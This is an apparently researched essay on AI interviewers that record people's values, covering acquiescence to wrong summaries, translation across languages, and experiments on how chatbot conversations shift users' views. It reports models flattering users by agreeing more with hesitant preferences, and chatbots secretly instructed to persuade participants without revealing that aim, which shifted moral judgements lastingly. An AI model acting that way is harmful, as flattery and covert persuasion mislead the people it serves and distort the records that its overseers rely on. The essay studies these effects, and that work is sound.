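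A participant's explanation is weak evidence that a summary is right. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, people gave reasons for views they had just rejected, so an AI interviewer that asks "Why does this matter to you?" after an inaccurate summary may well get a convincing answer. An analyst might take that answer as a sign that the participant wasn't just agreeing to be polite.

An AI's summary is visibly somebody else's work, though, whereas people in the park saw their own marks on a sheet of paper and had little reason to suspect that the statements had changed. *Depolarizing American voters* gives some reason to think this difference matters. People corrected only 12% of altered answers in an experiment that used a paper trick, but 41% in another where a computer fault was a believable explanation. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the cause isn't certain. But people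 may correct a summary more often if the interviewer tells them plainly that it makes mistakes.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an AI's summary of a person's own values. In the closest test, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

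One participant in Wu's experiment preferred an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the responses were swapped, the participant praised the other one, which described Lucifer as a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". Most people have no settled opinion about two such texts, so they would probably accept a swapped summary of their own values less often. Some participants' explanations also drew on the response they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it but did not notice or report the swap.

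### When the model agrees with the participant

The opposite fault is sycophancy. People often start with a slight preference they haven't thought through, and a model that agrees with it can make it look like a conviction. Such agreement may seem harmless in an interview because the participant's view is the one that counts.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Each model had to answer yes or no. When the user stated a preference before asking which option was better, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points across all models. Parikh tested both options in every decision, so the models' own preferences couldn't explain the increase.

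Hesitant users received even more agreement than confident ones. Ending a statement with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement by 27 points. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a model can read "maybe" as asking only whether an option might be better. But the gap was still 21 points with a wording that made this reading less likely. Many newer models agreed less when a user added "right?", so developers may have trained them to resist obvious requests for approval. Claude Fable 5 was one of these models, but it agreed more than usual when a user added "maybe?".

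People are often hesitant when interviewed about their values. Someone asked whether a chatbot should put honesty or kindness first might reply, "Honesty, I suppose, maybe?" The model summarises this as "You believe honesty should come first." The participant approves the summary because it is roughly right, but the record no longer shows their hesitation.

The percentages can be right even when the model overstates preferences throughout a study. Suppose 55 of 100 participants lean very slightly towards honesty and 45 very slightly towards kindness. If the model turns each lean into a firm priority, 55 summaries will put honesty first and 45 will put kindness first. A developer would see a public split between two convictions and might build two versions of a chatbot, although nearly everybody would have accepted a balance between honesty and kindness.

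Parikh tested models with yes/no questions, not interviews with real people. It remains unclear how much an agreeable interviewer strengthens a participant's view, rather than the record of it. A study could measure this by asking people how sure they are before the model reacts and again after they approve the summary. Designers can also ask for the first rating in every interview and store it with the card, so that a weak preference is recorded as weak.

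### Better ways to ask for approval

Krosnick and Presser advise against yes/no and agree/disagree questions altogether. They recommend offering competing views and asking people to choose, because this produces more valid and reliable answers. An AI interviewer could likewise show several summaries in place of one. For the person who wanted a chatbot to tell her mother the truth without frightening her, they might be:

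- Her mother should have all the facts, even if they are upsetting.
- Her mother's peace of mind matters more than a complete answer.
- Her mother should decide how much she wants to hear.

A participant who would have said yes to any of these summaries now has to compare them. The software should shuffle the order, since people reading a list tend to take the first acceptable option. It should also include "none of these" and an empty box, although the NORC results suggest few people would use them. The main weakness is that if one model writes all the options, they may all contain the same mistake about the participant. A second model or a researcher could write some of them.

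If there is only one summary, the interviewer can at least ask how well it describes the person's view, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely". In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) used experiments within representative surveys and found that scales written for each question produced much higher-quality answers than agree/disagree scales. The improvement is modest, however, because Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, in *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers*, describe the overall evidence for item-specific questions as "more mixed than one might expect".

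A deliberately wrong summary would show how much an approval is worth. The software gives a small random share of participants a decoy that reverses two priorities or drops a condition, and counts how many approve it. Let *d* be the share who approve a wrong summary, *a* the share who approve an accurate one, and *q* the share of the model's real summaries that are accurate. The overall approval rate for real summaries is then

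*A* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*d*, which gives *q* = (*A* − *d*)/(*a* − *d*).

An excellent interviewer and a poor one can get the same approval rate, depending on how readily people approve decoys. Suppose people approve 95% of the real summaries and would approve 98% of accurate ones. If they approve only 20% of decoys, about 96% of the real summaries are accurate, but if they approve 90% of decoys, only about 63% are.

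A decoy must resemble the mistakes the model makes. People will reject a card about football in an interview about abortion, so the organisation would learn nothing from it. In the Moral Graph trial, 95% of participants later said the card the software had matched to them represented them well. A useful comparison would be the approval rate for a card picked at random from the same topic. If 85% approved the random card, the 95% figure would be much weaker evidence that the matching worked.

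Decoys also involve deceiving people about their own values. The interviewer should reveal the decoy straight away, delete it and show the real summary. Analysts should treat separately anything participants say after seeing a decoy, because the decoy may have influenced it.

Another approach is for the participant to write one or two sentences about what matters to her before she sees the model's version, and for the organisation to store both. But people who struggle to write will produce less detailed statements, and many will return to the slogans that the interview was meant to get past. A less demanding option is for the model to write the summary and the software to highlight every idea that didn't come from the participant. In the published interview, the software would have highlighted "loyalty and blessing", and the participant could have kept the phrase or struck it out.

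The organisation can also ask for approval a few days later, when the participant is no longer tired or in the middle of a friendly conversation. She could choose her own card from among several on the same topic, which is harder than approving the only one on the screen. Some people won't come back. Others will have changed their minds, so a rejection doesn't prove that the original card was wrong. To separate these effects from acquiescence, the organisation could ask a random half of participants to approve their cards immediately as well, and have everyone explain any later correction.

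## Interviews in many languages

Anthropic held its 80,508 interviews in 70 languages and used them to compare hopes and fears around the world. The comparison is fair only if the questions meant the same thing to participants in Seoul and Lyon, and even a correct translation doesn't guarantee that.

### Correct translations that don't match

The European Social Survey, a long-running study of attitudes in many countries, measures values with a questionnaire called the Human Values Scale. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. One item in the newest version describes someone who thinks it is important "that the state is strong and can defend its citizens". *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this version in Germany with 21 participants,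 in Arabic, German and Russian. One comment was that it wasn't clear which state the item meant. Even a perfect translation of "the state" can leave a Ukrainian refugee in Germany to decide whether it means Ukraine or Germany, which most Germans never have to do.

Some refugees also asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or now, so the researchers added "now" to the instructions. A note also tells translators that "the state" means the country where the respondent lives. The English items use "they" to avoid specifying a gender, but a French version may have to use "elle" (she) because the French word for "person" is feminine.

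Translations can also change between rounds of a survey. The University of Michigan's *Inglehart cited in story on perceived translational issues in World Values Survey* summarises an article's argument that apparent changes in several countries' values were at least partly due to new translations of the survey's questions. This charge is serious because the survey is known for its long-term trends. *Global attitude measurement* (1998) describes one of them, a worldwide move away from material concerns and towards free expression and democracy.

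### How survey teams translate a questionnaire

The European Social Survey (ESS) writes its questions in British English. According to the survey's *Translation* page, each national team translates them into every language that at least 5% of its country's population speaks as a first language. The teams follow a procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) gives the rules for this procedure.

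Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) describe a process in which translators first draft translations independently of one another. Reviewers then go through the drafts with the translators, and an adjudicator decides when a version is ready to test on respondents and when it is final. The team documents its decisions so that other researchers can find out why it chose a particular word.

NORC, which runs the US General Social Survey, considers the joint discussion the main strength of the procedure. The discussion prevents one translator's dialect or habits from dominating the text, and it produces a good translation however the first draft was made. A language model could therefore write the first draft, as long as people who know the language then discuss it together.

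Back-translation is a cheaper check. A person or a model translates the questionnaire back into the original language without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the two versions. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, used a language model to translate in both directions. One of its authors read the back-translations, and an author fluent in French also reviewed a preliminary French version. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, used human translators. Several of them translated the same questions to let the researchers measure agreement, and machine back-translation provided an additional check on some questions.

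Back-translation would have missed the problem with "the state", because the Russian term translates back into English as "the state". A stilted word-for-word translation also translates back to the original wording, and a skilled back-translator may correct a bad translation without noticing. The researchers see only the two versions in their own language, so they can't judge how the question sounds to a respondent.

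Benchmarks can have the same weakness. *M-GATE* (2026) scores models on sentences that they translate into another language and back, and most of these round trips score near the top of the scale. The three professional linguists who checked the scoring didn't see the text in the other language either. High scores on such a test are poor evidence that a model can translate a questionnaire about values.

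Most direct comparisons between models and human translators use text other than interviews. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), healthcare professionals rated human and model translations of medical material into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste for which models have little training data. The model's translations got high ratings, but the human ones scored significantly higher on both accuracy and fluency. Words such as "dignity" or "respect" are probably harder to translate than the name of a disease.

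### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the property that a question measures the same thing in the same way in different groups or languages. Statisticians usually define it with a simple model of how a person's value produces an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is how much the person cares about something, which nobody can observe directly. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the value rises by one point. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose value is zero. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, and it averages zero. A question is invariant if its intercept and loading are the same in every group.

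Suppose that people in two countries care equally about security, with an average value of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. They answer the item about a strong state on a six-point scale, and its loading is 0.4 in both countries. The intercept is 2.0 in the first country but only 1.4 in the second, where the word for "state" also reminds people of the secret police. The average answers are then

2.0 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.0 and 1.4 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.4.

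An analyst would report that the second country values security less, although the whole gap comes from one word. If the loading in the second country were 0.2, a real change there would also look half as large as the same change in the first.

Researchers can detect such problems if they ask several questions about each value. If people in the first country care more about security, they should score higher on every security item, in proportion to its loading. A gap on the item about the state but not on an item about personal safety would suggest a problem with one of the items. But if people in one country agree more readily with everything, all their scores rise, and the test can't distinguish this from a real difference in values.

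Equal loadings are enough for comparing how a value relates to, say, age or voting. Comparing national averages also requires equal intercepts, and well-known value scales often fail this stricter test. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz tested an earlier version of the Human Values Scale in 20 countries in 2008. They could distinguish only seven of its ten values, and the loadings for those seven matched across countries but the intercepts didn't. In later rounds of the survey, the scale came closer to equivalence among groups that shared a language than among groups that didn't. Translation may be one reason, though groups that share a language often have other things in common too.

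Some researchers think these tests are too strict. Christian Welzel built an index of "emancipative values" from World Values Survey questions, and critics found that it wasn't invariant. He and his colleagues replied in 2021 that national averages on the index still relate to other facts about countries, such as how democratic they are, in the way theory predicts. This is reasonable evidence that the index measures something real, but weaker evidence that a given gap between two countries is the right size, because a bias that also varies with wealth or education could produce some of the same correlations.

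The test has not yet been run on the new Human Values Scale. Sommer and colleagues expect the relative importance of values to stay much the same as under the old scale, but say this needs checking once the data are available. The test usually can't be run on an AI interview, because the AI asks one open question on each topic and then asks each person different follow-ups.

### Agreeing, and using the ends of the scale

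The tendencies to agree and to choose the ends of a scale vary between countries as well as between people. Harzing found both country differences in a 2006 comparison of students in 26 countries. Students who answered in English also chose the middle of the scale more often, and the ends less often, than those who answered in their native language. A native Hindi speaker's answers could therefore look more moderate in English than in Hindi.

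For the Human Values Scale, Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average across all the items from their score for each value. A person who gives security a 5 and averages 4.5 then gets the same score, +0.5, as one who gives it a 4 and averages 3.5. This suits value priorities because they are relative. Subtracting the average removes a tendency that raises every answer equally, but not the effect of one badly translated word.

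In Anthropic's interviews, Claude, rather than the participants, rated each participant's attitude to AI from 1 to 7 based on the transcript. Anthropic counted a rating of 5 or more as positive. Overall, 67% of participants were positive, and the share was at least 60% in every country. But two people who are equally satisfied with AI could get ratings on different sides of the cut-off if one comes from a place where people praise things warmly and the other from a place where they use more restrained praise, such as "not bad".

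### Follow-ups without a translated questionnaire

Anyone can inspect the European Social Survey's translations. The Swiss *ESS 2025 Questionnaire (Round 12)* (2026) sets out the English questions, the translators' notes and the final French, German and Italian texts side by side. Nobody could produce such a document in advance for follow-up questions that a model improvises in each language.

The nearest human equivalent to a model interviewing in many languages is an interview through an interpreter. Doerr (2005), in *Lost in translation*, distinguishes interpretation, which deals with speech, from the translation of written text. If an interpreter changes a survey question, researchers can at least compare a recording with the original, but there is no original to compare when a model composes a follow-up question in Korean. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026)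 let participants choose their language and had the model write its summaries in that language. The paper acknowledges that it didn't evaluate whether the questions were equivalent across languages or whether the summaries were faithful.

The best evidence that an AI interviewer might behave differently in different languages comes from Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*. The study analysed 309,815 conversations about subjective matters, such as whether to take a new job, in the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai. Claude showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, for instance by affirming people's ideas, and the most rigour in English and Russian, where it tended to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. It was also more deferential and brief in Arabic, and more cautious and detailed in English. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values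 that users expressed.

If Claude interviews people in the same way, it may compliment an Arabic speaker on a vague hope but ask an English speaker for details. The English transcript would then probably contain more worries. But the differences were measured in ordinary conversations from May 2026, and an interviewer's instructions might suppress some of them. Anthropic doesn't know what causes them. The four patterns it measured also account for only about 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Claude labelled the conversations too, and The Decoder notes that the company tested the labels for language bias but couldn't fully rule it out. Part of the difference would come from the labelling if, for example, Claude counts routine Arabic courtesies as warmth.

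Studies that question models in different languages have had mixed results. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a political questionnaire of 62 statements in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the relative political positions of the two models in four or five of the ten possible pairs. The broad pattern persisted with new translations, although the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) also found that models could respond differently to the same dilemma in different languages, and that the extent varied by model.

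Other researchers found much less variation. Weeber and colleagues, whose work Levy Yeyati and colleagues discuss, tested six models on 239 policy statements in five Western European languages and found negligible differences overall. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English with Chinese and found no significant difference on most of the cultural dimensions it measured. The paper describes this as a possible problem, because the models may be applying one cultural profile to everyone.

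An interviewer that behaves the same in every language can still suit some participants better than others. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) warn that a model's ability in a language doesn't ensure that it represents its speakers' culture. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used dilemmas that people had judged separately in each language, which ruled out translation errors, and found only scattered connections between the models' judgements and those people's values. Studies reviewed by Rahman and colleagues also found that models' leaning towards Western values persists across translations. Claude asked Anthropic's participants to say what a wish would make possible, which may come more naturally to somebody with a personal ambition than to somebody thinking of their parents.

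All of this is indirect evidence, since none of these studies compared the follow-up questions that a model asks in different languages.

### Regional results from 70 languages

In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of Anthropic's participants expressed no concern about AI, as did 17% in both Central and South Asia, compared with 9% in Western Europe and 8% in both North America and Oceania. Participants in East Asia were the least likely to worry about surveillance and privacy (7%, compared with 13% worldwide) and about governance (12%, compared with 15%). But 18% of them worried about losing their ability to think for themselves, slightly more than the 16% worldwide.

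Little of this difference is due to chance. With about 2,000 participants in Sub-Saharan Africa, the margin of error for the 18% is under two points, although Central Asia's figure comes from fewer than 500 people. Anthropic suggests that people in emerging economies tend to see new technology as an opportunity, that its users there may be enthusiastic early adopters, and that job losses seem remote where AI is still rare at work. These explanations are plausible, but the method could also have produced some of the differences.

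| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People hold different views | The gap remains in population samples that answer well-translated, fixed questions |
| Claude attracts different kinds of people in each region | The gap shrinks among people with similar jobs, ages and experience of AI |
| People differ in how readily they criticise, especially to an American company | The gap shrinks when a local university conducts the interviews |
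| The main question means something different in translation | Two good translations into the same language produce different answers |
| Claude asks fewer or gentler follow-ups in some languages | The gap shrinks when everyone gets the same translated probes |
| The classifier misses concerns in some languages | Native speakers find concerns that it didn't record |

If people are generally reluctant to complain, or the interviewer rarely presses them, every concern should come up less often. That roughly fits Sub-Saharan Africa, where concerns of all kinds were less common. There, 18.2% of participants worried about jobs and the economy, compared with 24.6% in North America. Excluding participants in both regions who expressed no concern at all gives 18.2 / 0.82 ≈ 22.2% and 24.6 / 0.92 ≈ 26.7%. The gap shrinks from 6.4 points to 4.5, so those participants account for some of it but not most.

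Differences in how Claude interviews in each language are a less likely explanation for the African result. Many participants in countries such as Nigeria and Uganda probably took the interview in English, the language in which Claude tended to ask for detail most often. Anthropic could check this by comparing only the English interviews from Africa and North America. If the gap stayed the same, translation could not have caused it.

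A general reluctance to complain doesn't explain the result for East Asia, because it would also have lowered the worry about thinking for oneself. People there may care less about surveillance, or they may avoid discussing it with a foreign company. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so most of the participants were probably in places such as Japan and South Korea, and the 7% shouldn't be taken as a Chinese view of surveillance.

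Wording could also have affected which concerns people raised. Claude asked whether AI "could be developed" in ways contrary to the person's vision. In English, this can refer to what companies build or to how things turn out. A German translator has to choose between "entwickelt werden", which suggests that somebody is developing the AI, and "sich entwickeln", which doesn't. The first might remind people of companies and governments, and the second of effects on daily life. Translators into other languages may face similar choices.

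Coding errors could explain the whole gap only if they were very large. If East Asians had mentioned surveillance as often as the worldwide average of 13%, the classifier would have had to miss nearly half of those mentions to produce a figure of 7%. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested how accurately models judge the values in a text. Accuracy differed between the best and worst languages by 26 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by less than 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier's task was different, so these results don't rule out errors this large, but they make them less likely.

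### Separating language from opinion

Organisations can prevent some of these problems by having teams translate the main questions in advance. An interview may have only half a dozen of them, so the full TRAPD procedure is affordable at least for the languages with the most participants. The model should then present the approved text word for word, and the organisation can publish all versions side by side. If a language has no reviewed translation, the organisation can still quote what people said in it but should leave their answers out of numerical comparisons.

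To measure the effect of language, researchers can recruit people who speak two languages well and randomly assign each person to be interviewed in one of them. If 1,000 people are interviewed in Hindi and 1,000 in English, and about 13% express no concern, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an effect close to the ten-point gap between Sub-Saharan Africa and North America.

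A difference between the Hindi and English results in that experiment could come from the translation, the model's behaviour or the thoughts that a language brings to mind. The researchers could also randomly give half of each language group fixed, translated probes and let the model write its own for the rest. If the results differ between languages only when the model writes the probes, the model is the likely cause. Bilingual people tend to be more educated and more used to foreign companies than their neighbours, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other people.

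Native speakers should also audit a random sample of transcripts in each language. They can count the follow-ups, note which ones are leading, and mark praise or an unsuitable level of formality. Counts are better than overall ratings here because auditors from different countries may use a rating scale differently. Having all the auditors review the same few transcripts, translated into their own languages, would show whether some are stricter than others.

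Finally, classifiers and human coders should work from the original text, since translation into English can remove important details. In East Asia, 15% of participants hoped for financial independence, the largest share of any region. Anthropic's researchers noticed that these participants often connected it with duties to their family. One Korean participant wanted money to support their parents in retirement. An English summary that mentions only "financial independence" leaves out the parents and makes this sound like a wish for freedom from other people.

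Clearer coding instructions can also help. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, a detailed rubric reduced the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's best and worst languages from 16 points to 11. But native speakers need to check a sample again whenever the organisation changes the model. On the same test, Claude Opus 4.5 did well in Urdu, but its successor, Opus 4.6, did poorly.

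## Whether the conversation changes the values it records

Suppose a woman tells an AI interviewer that a chatbot should be honest with her mother about her illness. Ten minutes later, she approves a summary that puts her mother's peace of mind first. She may have said yes because she was tired and still think honesty matters more, in which case the interviewer has distorted the record. Or the interviewer may have changed her values, so that she now thinks peace of mind matters more. The interviewer has steered her either way, and the transcript might not show which happened.

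Better summaries and better ways of asking for approval can correct a distorted record, but they can't reveal a change in the woman herself, because she would now approve the new summary honestly. To detect that change, researchers need to know what she thought before the interview, or what similar people who weren't interviewed think. Some studies of AI interviewing have neither. Wuttke and colleagues, for example, gave their German respondents a full questionnaire on migration, but everyone answered it after talking to the AI. Austin and colleagues did vary the order, and people who first discussed immigration with an AI gave more favourable answers. But one measurement straight after the conversation can't show whether those people had changed their minds for longer than a few minutes.

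### Preferences that people form when asked

The example assumes that the woman had a view before the interview started. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic doubted that people always do. In experiments from the early 1970s, they offered people two bets, one with a good chance of winning a modest sum and one with a small chance of winning a large sum. Many people chose the safer bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of them put a higher price on the riskier one. The researchers found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

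Somebody with a fixed ranking of the two bets would not reverse it when the question changed. One explanation is that people attend more to the sums of money when asked for a price and more to the chance of winning when asked to choose. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than simply recalling one.

This view is most convincing for unfamiliar choices. People who drink tea every morning don't construct a preference for it when asked. But few people have ever decided how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Their broader values are older and more stable. According to research reviewed by Rahman and colleagues, a person's ranking of values changes slowly over years, while the values active at a given moment depend much more on the situation and better predict what the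 person chooses. A participant in a values interview may therefore be constructing a priority during the conversation from values they already held.

If so, there may be no earlier answer for the interviewer to distort. But it still matters who helps construct the new one. If two interviewers would have led the same woman to different priorities, the record depends on the interviewer, whether or not she had a view beforehand.

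Even reflection without an interviewer can shift the values people report. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Bernard, Maio and Olson on what happens when people think about the reasons for their values. It builds on the idea that people accept many values as truisms, without having had to defend them, so asking for reasons can unsettle those values. Rahman and colleagues also cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's value priorities, which found small to medium effects. One 30-minute exercise still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Those experiments generally targeted particular values, which a neutral interviewer shouldn't do. But AI interviewers routinely ask people why something matters to them, which is close to the task in the 2003 experiment.

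### An experiment with models told to recommend nothing

Rahman and colleagues found the shift towards personal interests with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini even though none of the models had been instructed to persuade. The researchers registered their plan in advance. Each of the 200 participants worked through three dilemmas posted on Reddit, all of which set the poster's interests against other people's. One poster was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city, although their partner liked the city they lived in. Another, aged 18, wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third, aged 23, had signed a tenancy agreement two hours away from his family, who relied on him for rent and for the care of a younger sibling. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the poster and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

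Only the second round involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The system prompt described the model as a thinking partner, named no values and told it not to recommend an action. Every conversation started with the same message, which asked for the main things worth weighing. Participants then typed freely and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The other 50 people read a fixed text, which the researchers had produced with the same three models, restating the considerations already in the post. In the third round, everybody advised on a new dilemma.

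The questionnaire was Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which resembles the Human Values Scale. It contains 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues split it into three sets of 19 so nobody rated the same description twice. In a separate test with 100 people, scores from each set closely matched those from the full questionnaire.

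The main result is a score that compares personal values with social ones. Seven of the 19 descriptions concern personal values. Four of these are about openness to change, such as wanting freedom and new experiences, and three are about self-enhancement, such as wanting success and influence. Ten descriptions concern social values. Five of them are about conservation, such as security and tradition, and five are about self-transcendence, such as caring for others and treating people fairly. The remaining two don't count towards the score, which is

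score = average of the 7 personal ratings − average of the 10 social ratings.

For example, a hypothetical respondent's seven personal ratings add up to 28 and her ten social ratings to 43, so her score is 4.0 − 4.3 = −0.3. She leans slightly towards social values, as the average participant did in the first round. After a conversation, she rates each of the three self-enhancement descriptions one point higher and changes nothing else. Her personal average rises to 31/7 ≈ 4.43, and her score rises by 3/7, or about 0.43 points, to about +0.13.

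From the first round to the second, the score rose by 0.43 points more among people who talked to GPT-5.4 than among those who read the fixed text. The difference was 0.38 points for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. To compare such effects across studies, researchers divide them by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. This effect size, *d*, was 0.51 for GPT-5.4, 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

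Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. People gave higher ratings to descriptions of success and influence, while their ratings for self-transcendence, which includes caring about other people, changed little.

### How long the shift lasted

By the end of the third round, which took a typical participant about six minutes, the differences between the three conversation groups and the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and all of them could have been due to chance. The conversation groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the readers' score had risen by 0.11, so about a third of the narrowing came from the readers.

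The effect may have faded because time passed, or because it was specific to the dilemma people had discussed and they had turned to another. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody returned to the second dilemma. An interviewer asks participants to approve its summary right after the conversation and on the same subject, when either explanation would predict a shift. A participant could then describe her priorities at that moment honestly, and the developer would still be wrong to treat them as lasting values.

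In the third round only, people who had talked to GPT-5.4 or Gemini had become more alike than the readers in how strongly they put some values ahead of others. They didn't agree more about which values came first.

### What participants noticed

After the conversation, participants rated the model on seven measures, including its trustworthiness, its likeability and the quality of its answers. The ratings were favourable for all three models. Together, the seven ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's scores moved, which could have been due to chance. With 150 people in the conversation groups, Rahman and colleagues can't rule out a weak connection, but an organisation couldn't have used the ratings to find the people who had shifted. Satisfaction figures such as the 97% in Anthropic's test on professionals wouldn't identify them either, since people may be just as pleased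 with a conversation that shifted their scores.

Participants also borrowed words from the model. The researchers compared each person's advice with the messages that person had received and with the messages the same model had sent somebody else about the same dilemma. For every 100 content words in the advice, about five to seven more appeared in the messages the person had received than in those sent to somebody else. Few people copied whole phrases, and those who borrowed most were not those whose values changed most. But anyone who analyses interview transcripts for participants' "own words" should expect some of those words to come from the model.

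### Why an interview might differ

Participants in this experiment wanted help with a piece of advice, and they began by asking the model what to consider. In an interview, the model asks the questions. A model that keeps to neutral probes has fewer chances to introduce ideas, so its effect might be much smaller. But people in a values interview talk about their own lives rather than a stranger's, and they may become more involved. Rahman and colleagues didn't test whether talking about their own lives makes people easier or harder to influence.

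The comparison with readers also doesn't show what caused the shift. Participants who talked to a model spent almost four minutes longer on the second round than those who read, and the models could raise considerations that weren't in the fixed text. The shift may have come from the exchange itself, from those considerations or from more time to think. No participants discussed the dilemma with another person or thought about it alone for ten minutes, so a human thinking partner might have had the same effect. However, the common direction of the shift is also consistent with the models themselves leaning towards personal values.

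The groups were also small. With 50 people per model, the researchers could reliably detect a difference between two models only if it was at least about 0.37 points, nearly as large as the whole effect. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether one model shifted people more than another.

An earlier experiment also included a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans before and after a chatbot conversation whether defence spending should go up or down. One chatbot argued for cuts, another argued for increases, and a third asked balanced questions. On an eight-point scale, support for spending fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for cuts, rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for increases, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral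 one.

Rahman and colleagues cite this as evidence that a neutral model can move people's preferences, but the result doesn't support that strong a claim. The drop of 0.25 points wasn't statistically significant after Wise and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. They also had no group that answered twice without a chatbot, so some of the drop may come from people being asked again. But the result doesn't show that the neutral chatbot left preferences unchanged either. With 122 people in the group, the margin of error is about ±0.2 points, so the true change could be close to zero or close to half a point. The neutral chatbot's effect also didn't differ significantly from that of the chatbot that argued for cuts.

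### When the model is meant to take a side

Experiments with deliberately biased models show more clearly how far a conversation can move people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds of them had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed it to favour one side.

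People with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without one to argue its side in any given sentence. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they had not just accepted its text to finish quickly. In a questionnaire afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect sizes for the two versions of the assistant were 0.22 and 0.19, about half of those in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, but the comparison is loose because the experiments measured very different things.

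Few people noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable when the bias agreed with their opinion, compared with 30% when it contradicted their opinion.

Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants at the end what they had thought of social media before the experiment. Their recollections differed by about 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used. A participant who says "I have always thought so" after an interview may therefore sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

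*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such effects. People who write with an AI stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ideas on the screen. In an interview that asks open questions, the participant still has to search her own memory. But once the model proposes a summary or a values card, she has something to evaluate, and she may never have the thoughts that would have come to her next.

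Warning people may not stop a model from influencing their values. Some of the same researchers, led by Williams-Ceci, published further experiments with biased writing assistants in 2026. Rahman and colleagues report that warnings didn't reduce the assistants' influence in these experiments, and that an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings did reduce how much of an AI's bias people took on in a different task, where participants classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that was wrong about some of them, and later classified samples without it. This may be because a sample has a correct classification, so a person who has been warned can look at it again, whereas someone who suspects that a model has nudged her towards kindness over honesty has nothing comparable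 to check.

The study with the longest follow-up comes from Hong Kong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, from 1 to 9. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. Its instructions described it as a coach with a "neutral position" but told it to persuade participants to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5, without revealing this aim. In the other four rounds, participants chatted about harmless topics such as cats and dogs.

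When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after the chats about harmless topics. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that discussed harmless topics, and Teng and colleagues infer that participants hadn't noticed the persuasion.

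The study is less conclusive than these figures suggest. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer again. The researchers checked for this by comparing acts that had started on the same side of the scale, and the immediate effect remained. But over the next two weeks, high ratings also fell for acts that nobody had discussed, which makes the lasting effect harder to measure. The result for stricter judgments comes from only 26 people. The control chats weren't about morality, so the study can't rule out that a neutral discussion of the same acts would also have moderated people's views.

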